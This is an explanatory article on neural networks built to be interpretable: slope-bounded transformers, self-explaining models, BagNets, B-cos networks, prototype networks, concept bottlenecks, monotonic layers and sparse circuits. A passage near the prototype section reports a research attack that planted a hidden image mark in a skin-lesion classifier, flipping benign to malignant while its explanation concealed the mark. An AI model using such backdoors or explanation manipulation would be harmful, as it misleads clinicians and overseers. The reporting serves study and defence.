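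The readable version was less capable than an ordinary network. It scored about 59%, against about 63%, on a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing gives 50%. In another comparison it took about twice as long to generate text. Other KAN variants matched the ordinary network's score without consistently beating it. Alves and Vicente could remove the least active 20 to 25% of the curves with almost no loss, but similar pruning also did little harm to an ordinary network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that nobody has yet convincingly shown that KANs work at the scale of large language models.

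### Slope bounds multiply

A network has a slope bound, or Lipschitz bound, of K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. Multiplying the bounds of stacked layers gives a guaranteed bound for the whole stack, so ten layers with a bound of 2 each have a guaranteed bound of 1,024.

Most deep networks make this worse by adding each layer's input to its output, so that a layer computes x + f(x). Even if f has a bound of 1, the sum has a bound of 2, which it reaches when f(x) = x. After 24 such layers, the bound is almost 17 million.

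Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep the bound small in transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. In a network of N layers, Newhouse and colleagues replaced x + f(x) with the weighted average

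((N − 1)/N) · x + (1/N) · f(x),

which has a bound of 1 if f does. Standard attention has no bound that holds for all inputs, so they rescaled it and limited the size of the values it receives. They also removed the layers that normalise values inside the network, and after every training step they capped how much each weight matrix can magnify its input.

These are their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on web text. Accuracy is the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly.

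| Cap on each weight matrix | Slope bound of the whole model | Accuracy | Largest internal value observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is mathematically correct but rules out nothing in practice. In the common 32-bit format, the largest number is about 10³⁸ and the smallest positive one about 10⁻⁴⁵, so no change representable in this format could violate the bound.

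The true slopes may be much smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no value inside the last model exceeded 160, so it was far from the worst case that the product allows. But computing the exact maximum slope of a network is hard, and a measurement on one batch is no guarantee for other texts.

Small bounds do work on easier tasks. A transformer with a bound below 2, trained on Shakespeare's works, reached 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. A small image classifier with a bound of 15.2 was as accurate as an ordinary one with a bound of 7,619, and fooling it required larger changes to the images.

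### Sparse connections and the number of paths

If every unit has only four incoming connections, stacking layers doesn't change that limit, but the number of paths from the inputs to an output quadruples with each layer. There are 64 paths with three layers, 4,096 with six and nearly 17 million with twelve. A reader can check any one unit quickly and still be unable to follow how an input affects the output.

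Sparse weights also do not keep the number of relevant inputs small. Even if each unit receives at most four numbers, one output of a six-layer network can depend on 4,096 inputs. Ignoring an input altogether does survive stacking. If the first layer doesn't use a car's colour and no connection bypasses that layer, no later layer can use it either.

### A form that is empty from the start

Additivity loses its content when a second layer is added, but some forms have none even in a single formula. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from linear regression, where each feature has a fixed coefficient, and let a neural network θ choose the coefficients separately for each input:

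f(x) = θ₁(x) · x₁ + … + θₙ(x) · xₙ, or θ(x) · x for short.

For any one prediction, this looks like a linear model, with a contribution from each feature. But any function with f(0) = 0 has this form. For x other than zero, choose

θ(x) = f(x) · x / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. Multiplying by x gives f(x) · ‖x‖² / ‖x‖², which is f(x). If the form also includes a constant, even the condition at zero disappears. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say themselves that without further constraints the model is no more interpretable than any deep network, and *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a review of the field, agrees.

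The coefficients are not unique either. For the function x₁x₂, when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, θ could be (3, 0), (0, 2) or (1.5, 1). All three give a prediction of 6, but the first attributes all of it to x₁, the second all of it to x₂, and the third half to each.

All the content must therefore come from the training penalty. For raw inputs, it is the length of the difference

∇f(x) − θ(x),

where ∇f(x) is the list of f's slopes at x. If this difference is zero, the coefficients correctly predict the effect of small changes in the features. In the example, the slopes are 3 and 2, and the three choices of θ have penalties of 2, 3 and about 1.8. No θ that gives the right prediction can get below about 1.66, so the penalty does push the network away from functions like x₁x₂.

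A penalty of zero doesn't imply a simple function. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the inputs doubles the output, so the output equals the sum of each input times its slope wherever the slopes exist. If θ(x) is the list of these slopes, the penalty is zero at all such points, no matter how many layers the network has or how often the slopes change between regions.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue for the penalty on the grounds that explanations should not change much between similar inputs, and that their networks achieve this with little loss of accuracy. Their coefficients were much more stable than the explanations from LIME and several other methods that explain a network after training. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty. On data about reoffending and breast cancer, stability traded off against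 accuracy, but some penalty often improved accuracy.

For images, self-explaining models replace the pixels x with a short list of learned concepts h(x), so that f(x) = θ(x) · h(x). The stability penalty keeps the coefficients θ steady relative to h, but it does not keep h steady. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) made small changes to images of digits that left the predicted digit the same but changed the concept values. In one case, the concept values for a 9 became close to those for a 2, while the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test images, the distance between the altered concept values and those of a different digit was often smaller than the distance between the concept values of two unaltered images of the same digit.

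Zheng and colleagues also attacked a network whose coefficients θ are constant. Constant coefficients satisfy the stability condition perfectly, but the network's explanations were just as easy to manipulate. Most ordinary networks also have constant coefficients, since their last layer multiplies the hidden units by fixed weights. Calling those hidden units h(x) gives the network the required form but doesn't make them concepts that anyone understands.

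### Name a function that the constraint forbids

A reader can test any claim of built-in structure by naming a function that the structure rules out.

| Constraint | A function it forbids |
|---|---|
| Monotonic in x₁, with any number of layers | −x₁ |
| Additive, with one layer and no link function | x₁x₂ |
| At most pairwise interactions, with no link function | x₁x₂x₃ |
| Additive in every layer, with two or more layers and any continuous curves | No continuous function |
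| Slope bound of 10 | 11x₁ |
| Three layers with four incoming connections per unit | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₅ |
| θ(x) · x plus a constant | None |

What a constraint rules out depends on its exact wording. An additive model with a logarithmic link function can represent x₁x₂ for positive inputs, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. Splitting a network's internal values into named concepts and an unrestricted remainder, called the residual, rules out nothing.

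A penalty does not rule out any function, so the test has to be adapted. One can look for an unwanted function that incurs no penalty, such as the network with constant coefficients that Zheng and colleagues attacked.

The constraint should also forbid a function that the user wants to exclude. Limiting the slope of a car's price to €1 per kilometre prevents sudden jumps, but still allows the price to rise by €5,000 over the next 10,000 km.

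## How far do built-in constraints carry over to images?

The inputs of a car-price model, such as age and mileage, mean something to people. The inputs of an image classifier are brightness values, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. An additive model would need a curve for each value, such as the red value of the pixel in row 80, column 120, but that pixel shows something else if the camera moves slightly. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, point out that pixel-based explanations would also change with noise that nobody can see. Agarwal and colleagues concede that additive models are only as interpretable as their features, and this limitation applies fully to pixels. Monotonicity has the same problem, since there is no reason to require that more red in that pixel never lowers the probability of a fire engine.

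An additive model of pixels would also classify badly. Take two neighbouring pixels, each either black (0) or white (1), with an edge between them if they differ. For any two curves,

[f₁(0) + f₂(1)] + [f₁(1) + f₂(0)] = [f₁(0) + f₂(0)] + [f₁(1) + f₂(1)].

The two pairs with an edge have the same average score as the two pairs without one, so the model can't consistently score edges higher. Designers therefore apply the constraint to patches of the image, to the form of every layer, or to features from an encoder.

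### Adding up patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, made a network additive in patches. They started from ResNet-50, a standard image network, and changed most of the layers that combine neighbouring positions, so that each final feature depends only on a small square patch of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Their network, called a BagNet, computes a score for every class from each patch. It averages these scores over all patches to get the class scores of the whole image, then converts those into probabilities.

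A heat map of the patch scores is therefore an exact breakdown of the class score, for all weights and all images. But the constraint also prevents interactions between distant parts of an image from affecting the score. If two changes are more than a patch width apart, their joint effect is the sum of their separate effects. Brendel and Bethge note that five wheels and nothing else would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than a normal photo of one.

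On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, BagNets with patches 17 pixels wide ranked the correct class among their top five for 80.5% of the images. With patches 33 pixels wide, they did so for 87.6%, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, an unconstrained network from 2014. BagNets processed about 155 images per second, while ResNet-50 processed 570.

The heat maps showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photo. They identified book jackets by their text and confused them with printed T-shirts. In one image labelled "cleaver", green cucumber pieces on a chopping board led to the answer "Granny Smith".

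The maps also helped to locate the parts of an image that other networks rely on. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 most important squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured the drop in the probability of an ordinary network's leading class. For ResNet-50, the probability fell to 0.26 when the squares were selected using a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, but only to 0.38 with the best of four explanation methods that had full access to ResNet-50. This suggests that ordinary networks also use a lot of local evidence, although deeper ones combined distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 did.

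The computation within each patch is unconstrained. A deep network turns the 3,267 numbers in a 33-by-33-pixel patch into a score, and the heat map shows only that score. If a patch shows little besides fingers, a person can guess that the fingers mattered, but the constraint doesn't guarantee that this interpretation is right.

### An exact sum over pixels

*B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced a constraint on the form of each layer, and Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, extended it to many common image architectures. An ordinary unit computes w · x, the sum of its inputs times its weights. A B-cos unit first rescales the weights to a vector ŵ of length 1 and then computes

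(ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1),

where the cosine is 1 if x and ŵ point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. B is a fixed number, usually 2. With B = 1, the unit is linear.

For the input x = (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit with ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction and outputs 5. A unit with ŵ = (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 with the input. It would output 3 if it were linear, but with B = 2 it outputs 1.8. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and it reaches this limit only when the unit's weights align with the input. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in images of that class.

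For any particular input, the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), and the output of the whole network is

f(x) = W(x) · x.

Each class score is then exactly the sum of one contribution per pixel. The network has no added constants, because these would contribute to the score without belonging to any pixel. In some networks that Böhle and colleagues trained with them, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the scores of the two leading classes.

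As with self-explaining networks, the exact sum alone rules out almost nothing. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but their coefficients generally lack the alignment that makes a B-cos map readable. The B-cos architecture encourages alignment, but whether the weights come to resemble a bird or a wheel depends on training.

A pixel's contribution also doesn't show how the output would change without that pixel. For the unit with ŵ = (1, 0), the first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes nothing. But if the second input falls from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the output rises from 1.8 to 3, so the second input was lowering the output despite its zero contribution. In a BagNet, by contrast, changing one part of the image doesn't affect the scores of patches that don't contain it.

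Böhle and colleagues tested the maps by arranging nine images of different classes in a three-by-three grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the image of that class. An even spread would give 11%. A B-cos version of ResNet-50 reached 90.2%. Integrated gradients, a common explanation method, reached about 27% on the ordinary ResNet-50 and 57% on the B-cos network. The grids contained only images that the networks classified correctly and with high confidence. The test also doesn't measure whether a person understands the evidence that the maps locate.

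Some of Böhle and colleagues' networks met the training goal by taking positive evidence for every class from the edges of the image, then using the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The maps showed this accurately, but to a viewer they seemed to show that the border of the photo mattered most. The researchers fixed this by changing the target values in training, which reduced the pressure on the networks to produce strongly negative scores.

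In vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, the pixels' contributions may not add up to the full class score. These models add a learned signal to each patch to mark its position, and part of the score can come from these signals. Böhle and colleagues saw no harm to the explanations in practice and left a version without such signals to future work.

### Converting existing networks

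Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, so in *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert trained networks into B-cos networks. They set B to 2, remove the added constants and continue training. The table shows how often each network's top-scoring class was correct on ImageNet. ViT stands for vision transformer.

| Network | Ordinary | B-cos from scratch | Converted to B-cos |
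|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ViT, smallest | 70.3% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| ViT, largest, with convolutional first layers | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% |

Converted networks beat the ordinary ones for five of the twelve architectures tested, though the additional training may account for some of this gain. Conversion lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when it started from the newer ResNet-50 weights, which came from a longer and more elaborate training run. When Böhle and colleagues gave a B-cos ResNet-50 its own long training run, it reached 79.5%, 1.4 points below its ordinary counterpart. The B-cos version of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent design, was 5 points below its ordinary counterpart in the same comparison.

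Removing the constants raised the converted ResNet-18's score in the grid test from 47% to 88%, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

Arya, Rao and colleagues do not rescale the weights to length 1, because the trained networks rely on their original weights. They point out that many layers are followed by a normalisation step, which cancels any rescaling. Without rescaling, the exact sum still holds, but a unit's output no longer has the upper limit that was the original argument for alignment. Their networks still did well in the grid test, so the pressure towards alignment seems to work without the strict limit.

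### Exact maps of chest X-rays

An exact map also reproduces the network's flaws. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) reports conspicuous grid patterns in B-cos maps of X-rays. The patterns came from layers that shrink the image by keeping only every second position, which distorts fine detail. Filtering out the finest detail before shrinking removed the grids.

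On a dataset of pneumonia cases, the B-cos version of the network ConvNeXt-Base was 79.4% accurate, compared with 81.0% for the ordinary version. But it found 80% of the pneumonia cases, while the ordinary version found only 45%. Part of this gap reflects a different balance between missed cases and false alarms, but the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on that balance, also rose from about 82% to 88%.

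The evidence that the cleaner maps point to the disease is weaker. For ResNet-50, the overlap between the highlighted area and the boxes marking the pneumonia increased from 4.7% to about 10%, but the share of positive contributions inside the boxes fell from 24% to 20 or 21%. That share is still higher than an even spread would give, since the boxes cover about 12% of the image, but most of the positive contributions lie outside them.

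### Comparing with stored examples

Birdwatchers often justify an identification by comparison, for instance because the head looks like that of a known woodpecker. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network, ProtoPNet, that classifies in a similar way. An encoder turns the image into a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors. The next layer compares these with stored vectors, called prototypes, ten for each of 200 bird species. For each prototype it finds the closest vector in the grid, at distance d, and computes the similarity

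log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where ε is a small constant. The similarity is high when d is near zero and approaches zero as d grows. The score of a species is a weighted sum of all 2,000 similarities. For one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the similarity was 6.5 for a head prototype and 4.4 for a wing prototype.

During training, Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to a real patch that the user can look at. They prove that this replacement does not change confident, correct predictions if the prototypes move only a little. The arrangement of the feature space depends instead on penalties. One pulls each image's features towards a prototype of its own species, and another pushes them away from the prototypes of other species.

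With six encoders, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 2.9 points above the ordinary network's to 3.5 points below it. The best single ProtoPNet reached 80.2% on photos cropped to the bird. These results may be somewhat too high, because *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that accuracy on the test images influenced training in the original code.

### Similar to whom?

The explanation "this looks like that" works only if what the network scores as similar also looks similar to the user. Brendel and Bethge had warned, in a footnote about an early version of ProtoPNet, that two images with similar features need not share anything a person would recognise. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) confirmed this with two experiments.

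In the first, they added noise to photos of birds, changing each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, too little for people to notice. The networks still named the right species, but matched a head prototype to the bird's stomach with high similarity. For a ProtoPNet based on ResNet-18, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest prototypes to a wrong place in 99.5% of 200 test images. Training on images with deliberately harmful noise reduced this to 34%, but accuracy on normal photos fell from 75.8% to 56.3%.

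In the second experiment, without an attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as JPEG files, as might happen if the photos came from different sources. The ResNet-18 version had an accuracy of 80.2% on test photos compressed in the same way, but 44.8% on the original test photos, which look almost the same to a person. The network had used traces of compression to tell species apart, while its explanations pointed to heads and wings. When they instead compressed a random half of all training photos, accuracy was 74.7% on the compressed test set and 76.3% on the original one. The similarities also became more stable but still changed somewhat with compression.

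Others have tried to improve the match between features and appearance. PIP-Net, a later prototype network, trains its encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image. It also allows only non-negative weights in the last layer, so finding a prototype in an image can never lower any class's score. This is the same sign constraint as in monotonic networks, applied to learned features. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* ties each prototype to particular pixels. It uses a shallower network to do this, but still reports higher accuracy than ProtoPNet. *COMIX* (2025) builds its prototype explanations on B-cos layers.

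The problem persists in newer networks. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, took ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, and replaced its bird prototypes with the closest feature vectors they found in photos of cars. The network still identified bird species with 85% accuracy, but its explanations now compared parts of birds with parts of cars. They also manipulated a PIP-Net that classifies skin lesions, so that a hidden mark in the image changed its answer from benign to malignant and the explanation did not show the mark. This attack requires influence over the training process or the data, which a hospital that obtains a network from elsewhere usually cannot rule out.

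### Guaranteed form and learned meaning

ProtoViT kept its built-in structure when the birds gave way to cars. Each score was still computed from similarities to stored image patches, exactly as the architecture guarantees. The guarantee covers how the last layer combines its inputs, and the meaning of those inputs comes from an encoder that training has shaped. Other designs for images divide the work in much the same way:

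| Design | What the architecture guarantees | What depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet | The class score is the average of the patch scores | Whether a patch score responds to the object or to something that often appears with it |
| B-cos network without position signals | The class score is the sum of the pixel contributions | Whether the weights align with recognisable patterns |
| ProtoPNet | The class score is a weighted sum of similarities to stored patches | Whether patches with similar features look alike |
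| Concept bottleneck | The prediction depends on the image only through the concept values | Whether each value carries its named concept and nothing else |

BagNets and B-cos networks guarantee a little more than the others because the terms in their sums correspond to places in the image. A reader can be sure where a contribution comes from, but still has to work out what the network responded to there.

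### How a concept unit can leak

Concept bottleneck models, such as the one for knee x-rays by Koh and colleagues, use human labels to give meaning to the inputs of the last layer. They therefore depend less on features happening to correspond to appearance, but a unit can match every label and still carry other information.

Suppose that the severity of arthritis is 2 points for a bone spur plus 1 point for a narrowed joint, and that all four combinations are equally common. The model has only one concept unit, for bone spurs, with values between 0 and 1. During training, the encoder and the last layer might arrive at the following solution, in which the predicted severity is 5 times the unit's value minus 1:

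| Bone spur | Narrowed joint | True severity | Value of the "bone spur" unit | Prediction | Prediction after a correct overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 4 |

If values above 0.5 count as "yes", the unit is right about the spur in every case, and the predictions are perfect. But the difference between 0.2 and 0.4 shows whether the joint is narrowed, though the unit is named only for the spur. A radiologist would probably read 0.4 as doubt about the spur. If they replace the values with the correct ones, 0 or 1, every prediction gets worse, and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 2.5.

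Without leakage, the unit would output exactly 0 or 1, and the best predictions would be 0.5 and 2.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The leaking model looks better on the usual measures because its concept accuracy is the same and its predictions are more accurate. The overwriting test reveals the leakage, and so does predicting the narrowing from the unit's exact value among patients with the same spur status. Here those predictions are always right, while guessing would be right half the time.

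### Joint, sequential and independent training

How much leakage training encourages depends on the order in which the two parts learn.

Joint training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the concept error. The leaking solution in the table has a mean squared concept error of 0.1, so its total loss is 0.1λ. The honest solution has a total loss of 0.25, so the leaking one has the lower loss whenever λ is below 2.5. A larger λ doesn't prevent leaking if the last part of the model is flexible enough to distinguish values such as 0.001 and 0.002, which add almost nothing to the concept error but still reveal the narrowing.

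In sequential training, the encoder first learns only to predict the concepts. Its weights then stay fixed while the last part of the network learns to predict severity from the encoder's outputs. The error in predicting severity can no longer push extra information into the unit, but the unit may already contain some. If spurs are harder to see in narrowed joints, the encoder's predictions of spurs will be less certain there, and the last part can learn to use this uncertainty as a sign of narrowing.

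Independent training removes this opportunity by training the last part on the true labels, 0 and 1. In the example, it learns to predict 0.5 without a spur and 2.5 with one, so overwriting a value has the effect a radiologist would expect. However, the last part never learns to allow for the encoder's mistakes. The encoder's graded outputs can also affect predictions when the model is used. If the last part is linear, a value of 0.2 gives a predicted severity of 0.9.

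Rounding each unit's value to 0 or 1 before the last part of the network is a built-in constraint that limits the unit to one yes-or-no answer, which makes the leak in the table impossible. The constraint doesn't determine what the 0 or 1 means, though. Twenty binary units have more than a million possible patterns, and a jointly trained network could still pass on other information through wrong values for a few rarely needed concepts. Rounding also has no useful gradient, which makes joint training harder.

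A more direct remedy in the example is to add a unit for the narrowed joint. The model can then predict severity perfectly from two units that each encode only their own concept, so leaking extra information no longer improves its predictions. For real x-rays, nobody has a complete list of everything that matters, so leaking usually still helps to some degree.

Several extensions make concept models more accurate or easier to build, but tie the concepts less closely to human labels. Baniecki and Biecek describe concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a mixture of two learned vectors instead of a single value, so each concept has more room for information that its name doesn't cover. Other methods generate the list of concepts automatically. This removes the need for human labels and allowed concept bottlenecks to work on ImageNet, but the concept names are then only as reliable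 as the system that matched them to images.

### Concepts without labels

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) criticise prototype networks and concept bottlenecks because the encoders in both remain uninterpretable. They start from a trained B-cos network and insert a sparse autoencoder at one or more layers. The autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each internal vector as a combination of a few items, which they call concepts, from a large learned dictionary. Their dictionaries had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which at most 8, 16 or 32 could be active at each position in the image.

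The later layers receive only the vector rebuilt from these concepts, so the residual, which is whatever the concepts fail to capture, can't affect the prediction. Because every part keeps the B-cos form, each class score is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly a sum over pixels. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than three points compared with the original B-cos networks.

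They asked 38 volunteers to rate how easily they could find a meaning in a concept from the ten images that activated it most. The volunteers rated these concepts much higher than single units of the B-cos network. Showing which pixels contributed raised the ratings further, by about half a point out of five for concepts in early layers. The meaning a person finds in a concept may differ from the role it plays in the network. But removing concepts in order of their contribution lowered the class scores faster than ordering them by other importance measures, so the contributions reflect something the network uses.

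In one example, the network classified a photo of a basketball game as volleyball. The breakdown showed that concepts for balls, jerseys, people in shirts and limbs had supported both basketball and volleyball. People came up with these descriptions by looking at the example images. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to name the same concepts, it produced "balls" and "jerseys" for the first two, but "rugby" for the people in shirts and "flexible" for the limbs.

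## Which built-in constraints have been tried inside language models?

Words, unlike pixels, already mean something to people, but an additive language model, which sums one score per word, would get many sentences wrong. Replacing "good" with "bad" would change the total by the same amount in "the food was good" and in "the food was not good", although the second change should make the review more favourable. Language models need interactions between words, so designers constrain individual layers or the final step of the prediction. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort such designs into five families and note that researchers have tested most of them only at small or moderate scale.

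### The two parts of a transformer layer

A transformer represents each token of a text by a list of numbers, its hidden state. Every layer changes this state twice, each time by adding something to it. Leaving out normalisation, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, do, the two steps are

h ← h + attention(h, states of other tokens)
h ← h + W_out · σ(W_in · h).

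In the attention step, the model scores how relevant each of the other tokens is, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted sum of information from those tokens. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, using a small ordinary network with one hidden layer. The units in that layer are the neurons that researchers usually try to interpret.

Attention is hard to make monotonic because its weights depend on the same states that it averages. Suppose a token attends equally to two others, with values 10 and 2, so its output is 6. Increasing a feature of the token with value 2 might raise that token's value to 3 and its attention weight from 0.5 to 0.8. The output would then fall to 0.2 · 10 + 0.8 · 3 = 4.4, even though the input increased.

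### A monotonic feed-forward layer

Cooper and colleagues argue that words such as "not" or "except" should be able to reverse a meaning through attention, where the reversal is explicit, and that the feed-forward step should then only refine the result. They therefore constrain the feed-forward step and leave attention unconstrained.

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a meaning of their own, so Cooper and colleagues define "more" using a few chosen directions in the space of hidden states, which form the rows of a matrix A. Multiplying A by a hidden state h gives one reading per direction. The directions may come from linear probes, which are weighted sums of the hidden state fitted to pairs of prompts where one is stronger than the other, such as a statement that a medicine has side effects and a statement that it has severe ones. A state h′ counts as at least as strong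 as h if none of its readings is lower.

The new feed-forward step is

F(h) = h + A⁺ g(Ah).

Here g is a small network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions, so it is monotonic, as explained earlier for sign-constrained networks. The matrix A⁺ turns readings back into a change in the hidden state. Because AA⁺ = I, adding A⁺v to a state changes its readings by exactly v. A and A⁺ stay fixed while g is trained.

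The proof takes one line. The readings after the step are

A F(h) = Ah + AA⁺ g(Ah) = Ah + g(Ah).

If every reading of h′ is at least as high as the corresponding reading of h, then every entry of g(Ah′) is at least as high as the corresponding entry of g(Ah), and the same is true of the sum. The step therefore preserves the order for every setting of g's weights and every pair of hidden states.

Suppose the state has two numbers and there is one direction, A = (1, 1), so that the reading is the sum of the two numbers. The states (3, 1) and (0, 5) then have readings of 4 and 5. If g(4) = 2 and g(5) = 3, the step adds 1 to each number of the first state and 1.5 to each number of the second. The results are (4, 2) and (1.5, 6.5), with readings of 6 and 8, so the second state still has the higher reading. The guarantee does not cover the order of the individual numbers, such as the first number,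 which is lower in the second state both before and after the step. With several directions, the guarantee also does not apply to two states if each has a higher reading than the other in some direction.

### Robustness, and a missing control

Cooper and colleagues tested the layer in T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, about 24 million of them in the feed-forward steps. They replaced these steps in the pretrained model with the layer, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further), mainly on summarising. For comparison, they fine-tuned an ordinary T5-small in the same way. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. An attack counts as successful if a small deliberate change to the input makes the model's result more than 10% worse.

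| Model | ROUGE-L, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L, XSum | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 26.6 | 13.3 | 69% |
| Fine-tuned, ordinary layers | 25.0 | 13.3 | 63% |
| Fine-tuned, monotonic layers | 24.2 | 12.9 | 19% |

The summaries became slightly worse, but by less than the margin of error for 200 articles. The paper's abstract gives the drop in successful attacks as 69% to 19%, but the fair comparison is with the fine-tuned model, and the drop from its 63% is still large. A second kind of attack hardly affected any of the three models, so its results don't distinguish them.

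Cooper and colleagues conclude that monotonicity caused the improvement, but that is less clear. The ordinary feed-forward step in T5-small reads all 512 numbers of the hidden state and has 2,048 neurons. The new step reads only Ah, so changes to the hidden state that leave Ah the same don't affect what the step adds. A narrower layer may be harder to disturb whatever the signs of its weights. Cooper and colleagues did not include a control with the same A and a g of unrestricted signs, which would separate the two explanations. They also don't state how many directions A contains, so a reader can't tell how much narrower the layer became. The attack rates come from only one trained model of each kind and 100 articles.

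The proof gives no reason to expect robustness, because it covers only one step of each layer. The attention before and after that step can reverse the order, and so can normalisation. The proof therefore does not guarantee that a more severe warning never leads to a milder summary in Cooper and colleagues' model. The slope-bounded transformers described earlier did have a bound for the whole model, though it was extremely large. The order also depends on learned directions. If the probe for severity partly responds to prompt length, the layer is guaranteed to be monotonic only in that mixture of severity and length.

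### Holding most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, constrain the number of connections instead of their signs. Training begins with all weights free. After each optimiser step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually lower the number kept over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. A zero weight can return if a later step makes it large enough, so training continues to determine where the connections go.

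This is a projection, like the corrections that keep a lattice's corner values in order, so the finished network has exactly the permitted number of nonzero weights regardless of the data. The rule applies to whole matrices, so it fixes the average number of connections per neuron, but a single neuron may have more. Gao and colleagues also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero at any point. They exempt one table from the limit on weights. This table adjusts the prediction using only the last token, and it is dense, but anyone can look up what it does.

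The models learned to continue Python code. To test whether their calculations had become easier to follow, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task they looked for a circuit, the part of the network that is enough to do the task. They gave every neuron and channel a switch and trained the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a constant times the number of parts left on. A part that is off outputs its average value over the training data instead of zero. This search for circuits therefore uses a penalty, although the limit on the models' connections is a built-in constraint.

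Circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models (those with no limit on their weights) that had the same loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the type of closing mark. The four central components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check them all.

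Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates the list's nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Using the circuit to predict an error that nobody had looked for is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram. But the circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and further parts that the description leaves out add 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Each of the three circuits they explained by hand took a researcher about a day.

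### What sparse connections cost

For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, partly because a larger network has more places to put those connections.

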